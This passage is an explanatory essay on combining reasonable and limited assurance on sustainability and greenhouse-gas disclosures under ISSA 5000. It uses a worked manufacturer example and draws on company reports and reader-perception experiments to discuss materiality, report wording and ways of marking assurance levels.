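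Analytical procedures, in which practitioners compare figures with expectations, are one of the clearest examples of the difference between the two levels. The manufacturer bought 250,000 megawatt-hours of electricity at an average of 0.4 tonnes of emissions per megawatt-hour, or 100,000 tonnes in total. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner's expectation has to be precise enough to reveal a material error, which here means 5,000 tonnes, equivalent to 12,500 megawatt-hours. The practitioner would probably work site by site. If one site's figure looked too low, the practitioner would need management's explanation and evidence to support it.

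For limited assurance on Scope 3, the practitioner's expectation may be only that emissions will rise or that they will fall. If the manufacturer bought 8 per cent more materials than last year, the practitioner might expect emissions from purchased goods to rise, and move on if they did. If they fell, the practitioner would have to ask management why and consider whether the answer was good enough or more tests were needed. The data can also be less detailed, such as regional totals instead of figures for each plant.

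Practitioners can also use smaller samples for limited assurance, because they can accept more risk that a sample is unrepresentative. Suppose 5 per cent of a large set of fuel entries contain an error. A random sample of 59 entries has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, compared with about 51 per cent for a sample of 14. ISSA 5000 prescribes neither number, and a real plan would also depend on the size of the entries.

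Most of Scope 3 is estimated. For limited assurance, the practitioner evaluates whether the company followed the criteria, whether it used suitable methods consistently, and whether any changes to those methods make sense. Reasonable assurance would require the practitioner to go deeper in at least one of three ways: testing the company's method, assumptions and data, working out an independent estimate or range, or looking for later events that confirm or contradict the figure.

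Testing is also limited in the value chain, because the manufacturer's practitioner probably has no right to enter a supplier's steelworks. In such cases, according to the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text, the work may consist only of checking that management followed the criteria and that the information is reasonable. The practitioner still needs enough evidence to support the conclusion.

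### When limited assurance turns up a problem

Even in a limited assurance engagement, a practitioner must follow up signs of a material misstatement. Under paragraph 148L of ISSA 5000, if something causes the practitioner to believe that the information may contain a material misstatement, they must do more work until it is clear either that one is unlikely or that one exists.

Suppose the manufacturer's reported emissions from purchased steel, its largest Scope 3 category, fell from 2,500,000 to 2,000,000 tonnes, although it bought as much steel as before. Staff explain that a supplier switched to a cleaner furnace. The drop is more than twice the materiality threshold of 225,000 tonnes, and the staff's explanation alone is weak evidence for it. The practitioner might ask for the supplier's own emissions data, check that the new emission factor applies to the steel the manufacturer actually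 bought, and recalculate the category.

The extra work can be as thorough as in a reasonable assurance engagement, if the practitioner judges that necessary. It covers only the matter in doubt, so the conclusion on Scope 3 stays at the limited level. If the factor turns out to belong to a different product, the practitioner asks the company to correct the error.

But the supplier might refuse to share its data, and the practitioner might have no other way to settle the matter. The practitioner then has a "scope limitation", meaning not enough evidence, and can qualify the conclusion, disclaim it (state that the evidence did not suffice for any conclusion) or withdraw where the law permits. The IAASB's model reports include a limited assurance report with a disclaimer and another with an adverse conclusion, so both outcomes are possible in limited assurance as well as in reasonable assurance.

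For Scopes 1 and 2, the practitioner has to react sooner, because paragraph 147R applies as soon as new information contradicts the evidence behind the original risk assessment, even if they don't yet suspect a material error. The practitioner revises the assessment if necessary and continues until the evidence supports a positive opinion.

The main weakness of the duty in 148L is that the practitioner has to notice something first. A practitioner who visits fewer sites and compares broader totals will have fewer reasons for suspicion. A mixed-level engagement can be better than two separate ones in this respect. When the team visits the manufacturer's plants for Scope 1, it may see lorries taking away far more waste than the company's waste figure suggests. Nothing in 148L restricts where the practitioner's knowledge comes from, so the observation would count even if the waste figure had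 only limited assurance. ISSA 5000 gives a similar example, in which a practitioner on a site visit spots a source of emissions that seems to be missing from the disclosures.

A company that hires one firm for emissions and another for everything else may lose this benefit, because the second firm might never hear about the lorries.

### Evaluating the errors

At both levels, the practitioner keeps a list of all errors except the clearly trivial ones, reports them to management and asks for corrections. If management refuses, the practitioner has to find out why. The practitioner then decides whether the uncorrected errors are material, alone or together.

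If a sample contains errors, the practitioner projects them onto everything the sample represents. For example, if a representative sample covers a tenth of the manufacturer's fuel use and understates emissions by 1,500 tonnes, the likely total error is about 15,000 tonnes, which is below the Scope 1 threshold of 20,000 tonnes but close to it.

An error that is material on its own usually stays material even if another error in the same figure partly offsets it. If the manufacturer left out 25,000 tonnes of leaks and overstated its fuel emissions by 10,000 tonnes, the practitioner would probably not treat these as a single error of 15,000 tonnes. The errors have different causes, and both need correcting.

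When the engagement covers separate metrics, the practitioner may judge the errors in each one separately, and can also add up errors measured in the same unit. Suppose the manufacturer refuses to correct understatements of 12,000 tonnes in Scope 1, 4,000 in Scope 2 and 200,000 in Scope 3. Each is below its own threshold, and their sum of 216,000 is below 5 per cent of the total. But all three make the company look better, and ISSA 5000 warns that errors in the same direction can give a misleading picture even when each is immaterial. The practitioner would therefore have to consider whether these errors do so.

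In a mixed-level engagement, the list of errors may contain ten in Scope 1 and one in Scope 3 simply because the practitioner tested Scope 1 more thoroughly. The audit committee shouldn't conclude from this that the Scope 3 data are cleaner.

### Totals that mix levels

The manufacturer will probably want to publish its total emissions of 5 million tonnes. Scope 3 emissions, which are under limited assurance, make up 90 per cent of that total.

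A 10 per cent error in Scope 3 would be 450,000 tonnes, nearly as much as Scopes 1 and 2 together. An error at the Scope 3 threshold would still be 225,000 tonnes, more than half of Scope 1. A 5 per cent error in both Scope 1 and Scope 2 would change the total by only 25,000 tonnes, or 0.5 per cent. The higher level of assurance therefore makes the Scope 1 and Scope 2 figures more trustworthy but barely improves the reliability of the total.

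The paragraphs of ISSA 5000 on combined engagements, materiality and misstatements have no specific rule for such a total. The IAASB guide's advice on combining levels doesn't mention totals either.

The definitions of the levels still suggest that the total can have limited assurance at most, unless the company pays for reasonable assurance on Scope 3 as well. To give reasonable assurance on the total, the practitioner would have to reduce the risk of a material error in it to an acceptably low level, which isn't possible after testing nine tenths of it only to the limited level. The company could also publish a subtotal of 500,000 tonnes for Scopes 1 and 2, which can have reasonable assurance because both of its parts do.

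There may be an exception when the part with limited assurance is very small. Suppose the manufacturer added only business travel, at 3,000 tonnes, to Scopes 1 and 2. Five per cent of the new total is 25,150 tonnes. The travel figure could be overstated by at most 3,000 tonnes, but there is no such limit on understatement, because the company might have left out most of its trips. The practitioner would need enough evidence to rule out travel emissions of more than about 28,000 tonnes. That is much easier than giving reasonable assurance on the 3,000, and checking total travel spending might be enough.

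### Ratios and shared data

The same problem is harder to see in a ratio. The manufacturer made 2,000,000 tonnes of product, so its Scope 1 and 2 emissions were 0.25 tonnes per tonne of product. If it had wrongly reported output of 2,200,000 tonnes, the ratio would have been about 0.227. The company would have looked 9 per cent more efficient than it was, even though its emissions figures were correct.

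Errors in the two parts can also reinforce each other. If emissions are 5 per cent too high and output is 5 per cent too low, the ratio is about 10.5 per cent too high (1.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.105). Each part would be just within its own 5 per cent threshold, but the ratio would be well outside a 5 per cent threshold. A practitioner who gives a conclusion on the ratio should therefore set materiality for the ratio itself and work back to how accurate the two inputs need to be.

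If output has only limited assurance, the practitioner can't give reasonable assurance on the ratio without further work on output. As with totals, this follows from the definitions, not from a specific rule. Emissions per dollar of revenue may be easier to raise to reasonable assurance, because an auditor has usually examined the revenue. The practitioner can use that work after evaluating the auditor's competence and whether the audit's scope and evidence are adequate for the purpose.

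Problems also arise when the same data feeds two published figures. The manufacturer uses its 250,000 megawatt-hours of electricity to calculate its Scope 2 emissions and also publishes them as a separate energy figure with limited assurance. To give reasonable assurance on Scope 2, the practitioner has to test the electricity data thoroughly. If the energy figure contains the same data and nothing else, its limited assurance label understates the work behind it, and the company could probably raise it to reasonable assurance at little extra cost. If the figure also includes diesel, gas or solar power from the company's own roofs, the practitioner has to test that data first.

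The same error can also be material for one figure but not the other. Suppose the manufacturer left out a plant that uses 20,000 megawatt-hours of hydropower, at 0.02 tonnes per megawatt-hour. The omission is only 400 tonnes of Scope 2 emissions, far below the 5,000-tonne threshold, but it is 8 per cent of the published energy figure, above a 5 per cent threshold. If the company refused to correct the omission, the practitioner could still give a clean reasonable assurance opinion on Scope 2 but would have to modify the limited assurance conclusion on energy.

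The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text covers part of this. Practitioners should consider whether an error in one item affects a more important calculation that uses it, and whether they need the same information for several disclosures. Company data used as evidence must also be reliable enough for that purpose. A practitioner who uses production records to predict Scope 1 emissions needs to test those records to the standard that Scope 1 requires, even if the published production figure has limited assurance or none.

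A figure may still get only limited assurance even if the practitioner has tested some of its inputs to the reasonable level. For example, part of Scope 3 covers the extraction and transport of the fuel that the manufacturer burns. The practitioner has already tested the fuel quantities to the reasonable level for Scope 1. But the company multiplies them by industry averages for mines, wells and pipelines, and the practitioner would have to test whether those averages suit the company's suppliers before giving that category more than limited assurance.

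## Writing and marking the report so that readers can tell the levels apart

In a mixed-level engagement, the practitioner writes one assurance report with two conclusions, and the company publishes that report alongside the company's own text and tables. Readers can lose track of the assurance levels in either part, but the practitioner controls only the assurance report.

### The IAASB's model report

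The most useful starting point is Illustration E in the IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025). It is staff guidance, so practitioners do not have to follow it. It shows an assurance report for ABC, a fictional listed company that reports under the IFRS Sustainability Disclosure Standards. The practitioner gives reasonable assurance on ABC's climate disclosures and limited assurance on the rest of its sustainability report.

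The title, "reasonable and limited assurance report", names both levels. Two sections follow, headed "Reasonable Assurance Opinion" and then "Limited Assurance Conclusion". The IAASB uses "opinion" only for reasonable assurance, the higher level, but this helps only readers who already know the convention.

The practitioner defines a label in each of these sections. The opinion covers the pages that ABC has headed "Climate-related Disclosures". The conclusion covers everything else in the sustainability report, which the practitioner calls the "Other Sustainability Disclosures". The practitioner uses these two labels throughout the rest of the report, so a reader can match most later statements to a level. Some of the remaining text applies to both levels, and some is divided by level.

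| Part of Illustration E | How it treats the two levels |
|---|---|
| Basis for the opinion and conclusion | One section for both, with a warning that limited assurance is "substantially lower" |
| Emphasis of matter (an important point that the company has disclosed, here doubt about ABC's survival) | One paragraph, stating that it modifies neither the opinion nor the conclusion |
| Last year's figures | One paragraph, giving the level for each label |
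| Other information in the annual report | One section, stating that neither level covers it |
| Management's responsibilities | The same for both |
| Inherent limitations | One section, with no mention of levels |
| Practitioner's responsibilities | Separate lists |
| Summary of work performed | Limited assurance only |

Management has the same duties for all the information because it must get every figure right, whatever the practitioner does afterwards. The practitioner's duties differ, so the report lists them separately, showing that the practitioner assessed risks for each assertion in the climate disclosures but only for each disclosure as a whole in the others.

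Paragraph 190(c)(iii) of the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025) requires the report to identify or describe the level of assurance, including any different levels for different parts of the information. Paragraph A542, which explains the rule, adds that the practitioner keeps the content for each level clearly separated. It states only that clear identification "may aid" readers' understanding. Paragraph 498 of the IAASB's implementation guide calls clear identification "needed", but the guide isn't binding. Practitioners may choose the layout, as long as the report includes the required elements.

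Practitioners may also write two separate reports, as KPMG did at South32. Each report is then simpler, and nobody can mistake one conclusion for the other. But a reader who finds only one report may not know the other exists, so the practitioner should probably mention each report in the other.

### Whole topics or single metrics

Illustration E divides the information by topic. Climate disclosures under the IFRS standards include Scope 3 emissions and the company's plans, so the practitioner gives reasonable assurance on those too. Companies more often divide by metric and leave Scope 3 at limited assurance, as BHP does. According to BHP's *GHG Emissions Calculation Methodology 2025* (2025), the company also engaged EY that year for reasonable assurance on progress against its emissions targets.

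The IAASB covers the uncertainty of Scope 3 figures and of the company's plans in a section headed "Inherent Limitations in Preparing the Sustainability Information". In Illustration E, it uses this section to warn that ABC's climate strategy depends on assumptions about events that may not happen. It also warns that ABC's Scope 3 figures are uncertain estimates, and that comparisons with other companies or other years may be unreliable because the rules allow several methods.

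The heading refers to preparing the information because the section covers limitations management faced when measuring, not gaps in the practitioner's work. A practitioner can't use the section to excuse insufficient testing. If there isn't enough evidence on a material part of Scope 3, the practitioner has to modify the opinion, however carefully the section describes the difficulty.

An uncertain estimate can have reasonable assurance, as BHP's methane emissions did. The model report's weakness is that it gives the limitations about two pages after the opinion, without indicating that they concern information with the higher level of assurance. Someone who stops at the opinion will see Scope 3 described as "fairly presented", just like a figure from an electricity meter.

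ISSA 5000 offers two ways to reduce this problem. The practitioner can add a sentence to the opinion pointing readers to the context elsewhere in the report. The practitioner can also state in the limitations section that Scope 3 has more inherent limitations than Scopes 1 and 2. Each takes only a line, and it would be sensible to use both whenever Scope 3 has reasonable assurance.

The levels are easier to mark when a company divides them by topic, because a whole chapter then has one level, and the total of Scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions can have that level too. When a company divides by metric, the boundary between levels often falls in the middle of a table.

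The label "Other Sustainability Disclosures" works for ABC because the practitioner covered the entire sustainability report. If the practitioner had covered only ten selected metrics, that label would include figures nobody had checked, so the report would have to list the ten. The IAASB has an older model for this case, Illustration 3 in the standard's appendix. It uses the placeholder labels "Information RA" and "Information LA", with instructions in the footnotes to give the exact location of each. IRBA, the South African audit regulator, has a similar combined model for ISAE 3000 (Revised), *Illustrative auditor's report on selected key performance indicators*.

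Illustration 3 is probably the better base for a company like the manufacturer in the earlier example, which has reasonable assurance on Scopes 1 and 2 only. The practitioner should replace the initials RA and LA with words, such as "Scope 1 and 2 Emissions" and "Other Assured Metrics", because few people outside the profession know what the initials stand for.

### Why the lighter work gets the longer description

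Under paragraph 190(i) of ISSA 5000, a limited assurance report must have a section called "Summary of Work Performed" that describes the nature, timing and extent of the procedures well enough for readers to understand the assurance they are getting. A reasonable assurance report needs only a brief description, which in the model reports is standard wording about assessing and responding to risks.

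The IAASB's reasoning makes sense for each level separately. A clean reasonable assurance opinion always rests on enough evidence for that level, so the IAASB thinks listing the tests would not help readers. Limited assurance covers a range, so readers need to know what the practitioner did to judge how much assurance a conclusion gives.

However, the two descriptions can mislead readers when they appear side by side. For the manufacturer's Scope 3 emissions, the report would list interviews with staff, comparisons with purchasing trends and recalculations of large categories. For Scope 1, the practitioner visited plants, traced fuel entries to invoices and tested controls, but the report would not have to mention any of this. The IAASB notes in paragraph A565L that the limited assurance procedures may look more comprehensive to a reader.

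Its suggested remedy is to explain the difference in the report. The notes to Illustration E provide wording for this, in which the practitioner explains that limited assurance covers a range and that, for this reason, "we give more detail about the procedures performed". But the IAASB's staff put this wording only in the notes, so a report copied from the illustration itself will have the same problem.

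The explanation helps, but readers still have to trust the practitioner that the unlisted work was more thorough. Stating what the practitioner did not do would probably help more, and the standard also allows this. In one of the IAASB's examples, the practitioner states that the work on estimates did not include testing the underlying data or developing independent estimates. The manufacturer's practitioner could write, "We did not visit suppliers or test the data behind their emission factors."

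The practitioner could also add a short account of the reasonable assurance work, since paragraph A561 allows separate descriptions for each level. Some practitioners may worry that readers would mistake this account for a complete list of the work, but a sentence stating that it is only a selection should prevent that misreading.

A summary also has to be specific to be useful. In Deutsche Bahn's *Independent practitioner's report on a limited assurance engagement on non-financial reporting*, which covers 2024, KPMG lists "analytical procedures" and "inquiries" but doesn't say which figures they concerned or how many sites they covered. The same list would fit almost any company. The IAASB's staff left the list in Illustration E blank, partly to avoid encouraging boilerplate of this kind. A better summary for the manufacturer would name the Scope 3 categories the practitioner recalculated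 and give their share of the total.

### Marking the company's own pages

Someone who sees the manufacturer's emissions table in a presentation won't have the assurance report at hand. The company therefore has to mark the assurance levels on its own pages, and the practitioner can then refer to those marks. The IAASB's guide suggests symbols or icons, separate headings, coloured sections, or a list in the assurance report or its appendix. Another option is a column in the data table showing each figure's assurance level. Some of these work better than others for someone who sees only one table.

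| Device | What a reader of one table can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol beside the figure | The level, if there is a symbol for each level and a key under the table | One symbol for "assured" hides the difference |
| Level column | The level of every row | Earlier years need a column of their own |
| Shading or coloured text | The level, if the reader knows the colour code | Easily lost in a spreadsheet or a black-and-white copy |
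| Appendix of covered metrics | Nothing | Precise, but only for a reader who has both documents |

Under ISSA 5000, practitioners may use a symbol to report only if a written assurance report is readily available wherever the symbol appears, for example through a link.

Deutsche Bahn, the German state railway, used shading to mark the two levels in its 2022 report. Some of the text received reasonable assurance as part of the statutory audit of the management report. Deutsche Bahn's *Further information on sustainability reporting* explains that the rest had the heading "Further information" and a grey background, and that an auditing firm gave limited assurance on it. Deutsche Bahn's *Sustainability Reporting* states that the company appointed that firm separately, so the two levels came from two engagements.

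A grey background showed a table's assurance level to readers who knew the code, but tables at the higher level were on plain white with no mark, so only readers who had read the explanation could tell their level.

By 2024 the company had replaced the grey background with grey type and arrows at the start and end of each marked passage. KPMG also gave limited assurance on three sections that it identified by title, and it excluded cross-references within the marked passages. If a table was in the middle of a long passage, both arrows could be on other pages, leaving only the colour of the type to show the level of assurance. Deutsche Bahn's *Sustainability reporting* states that no auditing firm audited its 2025 reporting under the European sustainability standards. A reader who had learned in 2022 that unmarked text had the higher level could not apply that rule to the 2025 reporting.

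In the emissions table in *Energy and emissions performance*, by the Dutch marine contractor Van Oord, one asterisk means "Assured values" and two mean that the company has revised a figure. Readers can tell from the table whether a figure was assured, but not at which level. If all the assured figures had the same level, one line under the table could state it. A mixed-level report would need a different symbol for each level.

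A short note near the front of South32's 2026 annual report refers readers to a nine-page KPMG assurance report on "select sustainability information", without naming the level of assurance. The note describes the assurance as being for the directors, which matches KPMG's limited assurance report, but the opinion on Scope 1 and 2 emissions is in the report to the shareholders. A reader who started from the Scope 1 figure and followed this note could easily end up in the wrong report.

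BHP's methodology document is clearer than any of these because one sentence gives the assurance level for each scope and names the reports in which the figures appear. But that sentence is in a separate document, so a reader who has only the emissions table won't see it.

A level column would pass the test best. The manufacturer's table could look like this, with invented figures for last year.

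| | This year | Assurance | Last year | Assurance last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 (tonnes) | 400,000 | Reasonable | 410,000 | Limited |
| Scope 2 (tonnes) | 100,000 | Reasonable | 104,000 | Limited |
| Scope 3 (tonnes) | 4,500,000 | Limited | 4,600,000 | None |
| Scopes 1 to 3 (tonnes) | 5,000,000 | Limited | 5,114,000 | None |
| Electricity (megawatt-hours) | 250,000 | Limited | 258,000 | Limited |

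The words stay with the numbers when someone copies the whole table, and they need no key. To fill in the column, the company must also decide on a level for the total, which it could otherwise leave vague. Companies may not like printing "None" in a table, but readers can interpret a blank as they wish.

### When only one conclusion is clean

The practitioner may find a material problem in only one part of the information. Under paragraph 190(c) of ISSA 5000, the heading of a modified conclusion must begin with "Qualified", "Adverse" or "Disclaimer of", and a combined report must clearly identify which conclusion the practitioner has modified.

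Suppose the manufacturer's Scope 3 figure includes 400,000 tonnes from transporting its products, and the haulage companies refuse to share the data behind it. That amount is above the materiality threshold of 225,000 tonnes but is only 9 per cent of Scope 3. The practitioner would probably write a "Reasonable Assurance Opinion" on Scopes 1 and 2 and a "Qualified Limited Assurance Conclusion" on Scope 3. The conclusion would be that nothing had come to the practitioner's attention "except for the possible effect" of the transport data. The effect is "possible" because nobody knows whether the figure is wrong. If the practitioner had found an error and the company had refused to correct it, the wording would be "except for the effect".

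The explanation normally comes first in the section on the basis for the conclusions. In a mixed-level report, the practitioner should also state there that the problem does not affect Scopes 1 and 2, if that is true. The problem may affect them, because the same fuel data can be used to calculate several figures. If the cause was fraud, the practitioner would also have to reconsider what management had said about the other scopes, because the IAASB warns that fraud is unlikely to be an isolated case.

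A qualification is enough only if the problem is not "pervasive". A problem is pervasive if it extends across the information, affects a substantial proportion of it, or concerns something fundamental to readers' understanding. If the missing evidence concerned purchased steel, it would affect 2,000,000 tonnes, or 44 per cent of Scope 3. The practitioner might then have to disclaim the limited assurance conclusion and still give a clean opinion on Scopes 1 and 2.

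How the practitioner groups the metrics could therefore affect the type of conclusion. If the limited assurance conclusion also covered water, waste, injuries and workforce data, the steel problem would be a smaller part of the whole, and a qualification might be enough. A qualification is less likely to be enough when the conclusion covers a single metric. In one of the IAASB's examples, an engagement covers only water use, and a failure in the company's systems leads to a disclaimer.

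The reverse case is easier to misread. Suppose the practitioner qualifies the opinion on Scope 1 because the manufacturer left out 25,000 tonnes of leaks, and gives a clean limited assurance conclusion on Scope 3. A reader might decide that Scope 3 is the more reliable figure, although the practitioner tested it less. The rest of Scope 1 still has reasonable assurance, and the reader knows that the leaks are missing.

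The rule about headings applies to the assurance report, not to the company's table. If the conclusion on Scope 3 is qualified, "Limited" in the table's level column would still be correct, but a reader would assume the conclusion was unqualified. The company should write "Limited (qualified)" and add a note with the reason.

### When the level has changed since last year

Sustainability reports normally show last year's figures beside this year's, and the practitioner's conclusion often covers only the new ones. ISSA 5000 then requires an "Other Matter" paragraph in three situations:

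- Nobody gave assurance on last year's figures.
- Last year's engagement had a different level or scope, in which case the practitioner must explain the differences.
- A different practitioner did the work last year, in which case the paragraph must give the type and date of that conclusion, and the reasons for any modification.

Illustration E shows the last of these. The year before, another practitioner had given clean conclusions on ABC's figures at the same two levels of assurance. The paragraph gives the level for each label.

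For the manufacturer, the paragraph could read: "Last year we gave limited assurance on Scope 1 and 2 emissions and no assurance on Scope 3 emissions." If many metrics have changed assurance level, the explanation may be too long for the report. The practitioner can then refer readers to an attachment or to the company's own pages. The two assurance columns in the manufacturer's table would contain most of the information needed.

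If the same practitioner gave the same level of assurance with the same scope last year, the standard doesn't require a paragraph saying so. Readers who don't know this rule may wonder whether last year's figures were assured at all, which is another reason to print the level in the table.

A change in assurance level matters most when readers look at the trend. The manufacturer's Scope 1 emissions fell from 410,000 to 400,000 tonnes, or 2.4 per cent. This year's figure has reasonable assurance, but last year's had only limited assurance, with a materiality threshold of about 20,500 tonnes. If last year's true figure was 395,000 tonnes, the error was below that threshold and emissions rose. The opinion on this year's figure therefore does not make the reported fall reliable, although the IAASB suggests that an error which reverses a declining trend may be material even below the threshold.

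Raising a metric to reasonable assurance also makes the practitioner more likely to find old errors. Suppose the first plant visits reveal a valve that has been leaking for years. Last year's Scope 1 figure is probably too low too. If the opinion doesn't cover that figure, the practitioner must still discuss it with management and carry out suitable procedures, and must add an Other Matter paragraph if the error is material and the company doesn't restate the figure. If the opinion does cover last year's figure, a material error that isn't corrected requires a qualified or adverse opinion. A company raising a metric to reasonable assurance should therefore allow time to correct the previous year's figure before it publishes the new one.

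## Whether readers notice the difference, and how mixed reports mislead

Marking the assurance levels clearly helps only if readers respond to them. Researchers usually test this by showing people a sustainability report from an invented company, giving some a version with limited assurance and others a version with reasonable assurance, and asking how much they trust it. Most experiments with investors and lenders find that they trust the report more with reasonable assurance, though the difference is smaller than auditors think it should be. Ordinary readers may see no difference between the two levels.

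### Investors, lenders and analysts

*Managing Expectations* (Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues, 2025) compared 117 MBA students, who stood in for small investors, with 110 auditors from large firms. All read the same disclosure about an electronics manufacturer's water use, with a report giving either limited or reasonable assurance, and rated their confidence in the disclosure from 1 to 11.

| Average confidence | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance | Difference |
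|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | 7.38 | 6.49 | 0.89 |
| Auditors | 7.52 | 5.80 | 1.72 |

The investors did notice the level of assurance. Their answers differed by 0.89 points between the two levels, a moderate effect of about half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much individual answers vary). The auditors' difference was almost twice as large. The two groups nearly agreed about reasonable assurance, but the investors trusted limited assurance more than the auditors did. The auditors could be wrong too, since the company was invented and nobody could check how often such figures contain errors. The evidence that the groups disagree more about limited assurance is also modest, because it passed the usual statistical threshold only on a one-sided test, which is more lenient.

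These participants had more help understanding the assurance level than most readers get. The limited assurance report stated that the work was substantially less than for reasonable assurance, and participants had to answer questions about the level correctly before continuing. Someone skimming an annual report would probably give the difference less weight.

Some readers misidentify the level of assurance even after both levels have been explained to them. *Investors' Reaction to Sustainability Disclosures Under Varying Assurance Levels and Assurer Types* (2026) explained the levels to 87 business students in Egypt, then showed each of them a limited assurance report followed by a reasonable assurance report. It excluded 39 students, or 45 per cent, for misidentifying the level. The other 48 reacted more favourably to reasonable assurance on all six questions. For example, when an audit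 firm had signed the report, their average willingness to rely on the information rose from 6.04 to 7.56, apparently out of 10. But everyone saw limited assurance first, so some of the rise may come from the order, or from students guessing what the researchers expected.

Whether an audit firm or another provider had signed made no significant difference to the Egyptian students. In an earlier experiment with 126 master's students, *Assurance of Sustainability Reports* (Hodge, Subramaniam and Stewart, 2009) found no overall effect of the level of assurance. The students placed more trust in reasonable assurance when it came from a leading accounting firm than when it came from a specialist consultant, but the type of practitioner made no difference for limited assurance.

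Bankers seem to recognise the levels more reliably, perhaps because they read such documents for a living. Quick and Inwinkl (2020), in *Assurance on CSR reports*, found that bank directors could tell the levels apart, preferred reasonable assurance and considered the information relevant to decisions such as granting credit. (CSR stands for corporate social responsibility, an older name for much of what companies now call sustainability.) *The Role of CSR Report Assurance and ESG Rating* describes an experiment with 156 bank managers on loans linked to a company's environmental and social performance. Assurance made the managers more willing to lend, and reasonable assurance could strengthen this effect when both the company's performance and its outside rating improved.

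Two other results don't fit this pattern. *The influence of firm performance and (level of) assurance* (Sheldon and Jenkins, 2020) cites an experiment by Rivière-Giordano and colleagues in which financial analysts were less likely to recommend a company with low-level assurance on its environmental disclosures than a company with none. The analysts may have taken the lower level as a sign that the company had avoided the higher one. In *The Influence of Sustainability Assurance Report Level and Format on Investor Judgments*, participants believed that limited assurance was the higher level, and they judged the company a better investment when it had limited assurance. One possible reason is that a limited assurance report describes the work at greater length, which the IAASB warns can make the work look more comprehensive.

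### Readers who assume that someone has checked

Sheldon and Jenkins's own experiment comes closest to testing ordinary readers. They recruited Americans online who had recently bought shares but did not trade for a living, and did not ask these participants to read as investors. The 153 people whose answers they analysed saw a drinks company's greenhouse gas figures, which were either much better or much worse than the industry average and had no assurance, limited assurance or reasonable assurance. Participants rated how believable the company's report was, from −3 to +3.

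| Company's emissions | No assurance | Limited | Reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than average | 1.44 | 2.08 | 1.65 |
| Worse than average | 2.10 | 1.40 | 1.94 |
| Both together | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.80 |

Overall, the level of assurance made almost no difference. The groups were small, so the true difference between limited and reasonable assurance could be nearly half a point in either direction. When the company reported good results, limited assurance made the report more believable than no assurance did, but reasonable assurance had no clear effect. When the results were bad, none of the differences between the three versions was significant.

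The answers of people who saw no assurance report may explain this. Their material didn't mention assurance, yet 62 of the 67 thought someone had verified the figures to some extent, and 52 thought the verification was at least moderate. The question asked how far the figures "were verified", which may have led some of them to assume someone had checked them. But if most readers already assume a check, as Sheldon and Jenkins suggest, a reasonable assurance report only confirms what they believed.

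Under the US rules Sheldon and Jenkins tested, a limited assurance report mentions that a higher level exists, but a reasonable assurance report doesn't mention the lower one. They cite an experiment by Low and Boo in which less informed readers distinguished the levels better when each report contrasted its level with the other. A practitioner writing a mixed-level report can easily include this contrast because the report already covers both levels.

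### Whether trust spills over

Trust may also spread from checked figures to unchecked ones in the same document. In *Integrated Reporting and Assurance of Sustainability Information*, Reimsbach, Hahn and Gürtürk gave 104 professional investors a company's audited accounts and its sustainability data, either in one report or in two. The sustainability data had either reasonable assurance or none, and a notice beside the data showed which. The investors rated the company's sustainability performance from 0 to 10.

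All the investors had access to the same data. Without assurance on the sustainability data, the average rating was 4.14 when the reports were separate and 5.71 when they were combined. With assurance, the ratings were 6.90 and 6.96. Combining unassured data with audited accounts therefore raised the average rating by 1.57 points, more than half of the 2.76 points that assurance added when the reports were separate. Combining the reports made almost no difference when the data already had assurance, which suggests that the investors were responding to the audit of the accounts and not to the layout.

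The pattern was less clear for how much weight investors gave the data and how attractive they found the company. The standard statistical test showed no significant interaction for either. Investors also made the mistake of rating the company's performance higher when its data had assurance, although a practitioner only checks whether the data follow the criteria.

In *Too Good To Be True*, Baier, Göttsche and colleagues (2021) describe an older experiment, by a different Hodge, with a similar result. Investors who received audited accounts with an unaudited letter to shareholders mistakenly thought the letter was audited too, and so found the whole package more credible.

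No published experiment seems to have tested a report in which some figures have reasonable assurance and others limited. Baier and colleagues' experiment probably comes closest, because it mixed assured and unassured topics. They showed 150 postgraduate students a textile company's report on four topics. Limited assurance covered either the topics that mattered most to the company and its stakeholders or the less important ones. Some students saw a green tick beside each assured topic, while others had to read the assurance report to find out which topics were assured.

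Students who saw no assurance rated the report's credibility at 4.50 on a scale from 1 to 7. Assurance on the less important topics hardly changed the rating, which was 4.49 without the ticks and 4.65 with them. Assurance on the important topics produced the highest rating, 4.86, without the ticks and the lowest, 4.24, with them. Baier and colleagues suggest that readers wrongly took the ticks for an attempt to mislead them.

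That result is fragile, so it gives a company only a weak reason to leave its figures unmarked. The effect lost statistical significance when the researchers put back seven participants they had excluded, two for weak English and five for unusual answers. A tick also conveys less than a column with the words "Reasonable" and "Limited", and nobody has tested such a column.

Spillover between two levels of assurance is probably weaker than spillover from audited to unaudited figures, because a figure with limited assurance has had some checking. Suppose Bhaskar and colleagues' investors had read the water disclosure, with limited assurance, beside emissions with reasonable assurance. If this closed the same share of the gap as in the experiment by Reimsbach and colleagues, about 57 per cent, their confidence in the water disclosure would rise from 6.49 to about 7.0. The auditors' average was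 5.80. The figure of 7.0 is a rough guess, since the two experiments asked different questions on different scales.

The contrast between the levels could also work in the opposite direction, so that readers trust figures with limited assurance less when they see that others had reasonable assurance. Researchers could test this simply and directly by showing two groups the same water figure with limited assurance, and showing only one group emissions with reasonable assurance beside it.

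### How a mixed report can mislead

A company can describe its whole report as "independently assured" when only parts of it are, or when most of it has only limited assurance. A claim that gives neither the level of assurance nor a list of the figures covered is a sign of this. Partial coverage is common. Baier and colleagues cite a study of 61 assurance statements, 87 per cent of which left out parts of the sustainability report. South32's note about "select sustainability information" at least showed that the coverage was partial. If people assume a check even when nobody mentions one, as most of Sheldon and Jenkins's participants did, they will probably read "independently assured" as reasonable assurance over the whole report.

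The fault is in the slogan, which a company could also print on a report with limited assurance throughout. But the slogan is harder to challenge in a mixed report, because part of that report does have reasonable assurance.

Many readers will miss assurance levels that appear only in an appendix or a separate document. A table has this problem if readers need a second document to find the level of each figure, as with the emissions levels that BHP explained in its methodology document. In the experiment by Reimsbach and colleagues, 14 of the 55 professional investors who received separate reports never opened the sustainability report, although its link was directly below the link to the accounts. Presumably even fewer readers would open an appendix about assurance. Using a single level would simplify the marks but remove the higher level that the appendix describes. Adding a level column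 to the table keeps the higher level and shows readers which figures it applies to.

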